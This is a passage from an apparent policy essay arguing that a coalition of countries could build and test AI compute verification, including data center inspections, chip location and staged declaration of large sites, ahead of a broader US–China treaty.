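Members could do much of the work on verification without the United States or China. Britain, Japan and the Netherlands could inspect one another's data centers, test the secure processors that check a chip's work and find out how often inspectors miss a hidden training run. They could also build a data center secure enough for the United States and China to trust with sensitive checks. Both governments could then judge a working system instead of a proposal.

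Scher and colleagues list other useful preparations, such as locating the world's AI chips, using satellite images to practice finding data centers, and planning how to respond to an AI incident. A coalition could do all of this for far less than an embargo would cost, with little risk of retaliation.

A partial treaty could also keep a text ready for a broader agreement. An AI disaster might persuade leaders in Washington and Beijing to accept limits they had rejected a month earlier, and they would have little time to write 15 articles and agree on definitions. If the partial treaty's members had already used the text, they would know which parts worked.

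Such a treaty could start quickly by having countries declare their largest sites first. In an example from Scher and colleagues, countries declare every site above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and every site above 10,000 within the next 30. A dishonest government would have more time to hide its smaller clusters, but inspectors would reach the most dangerous sites first.
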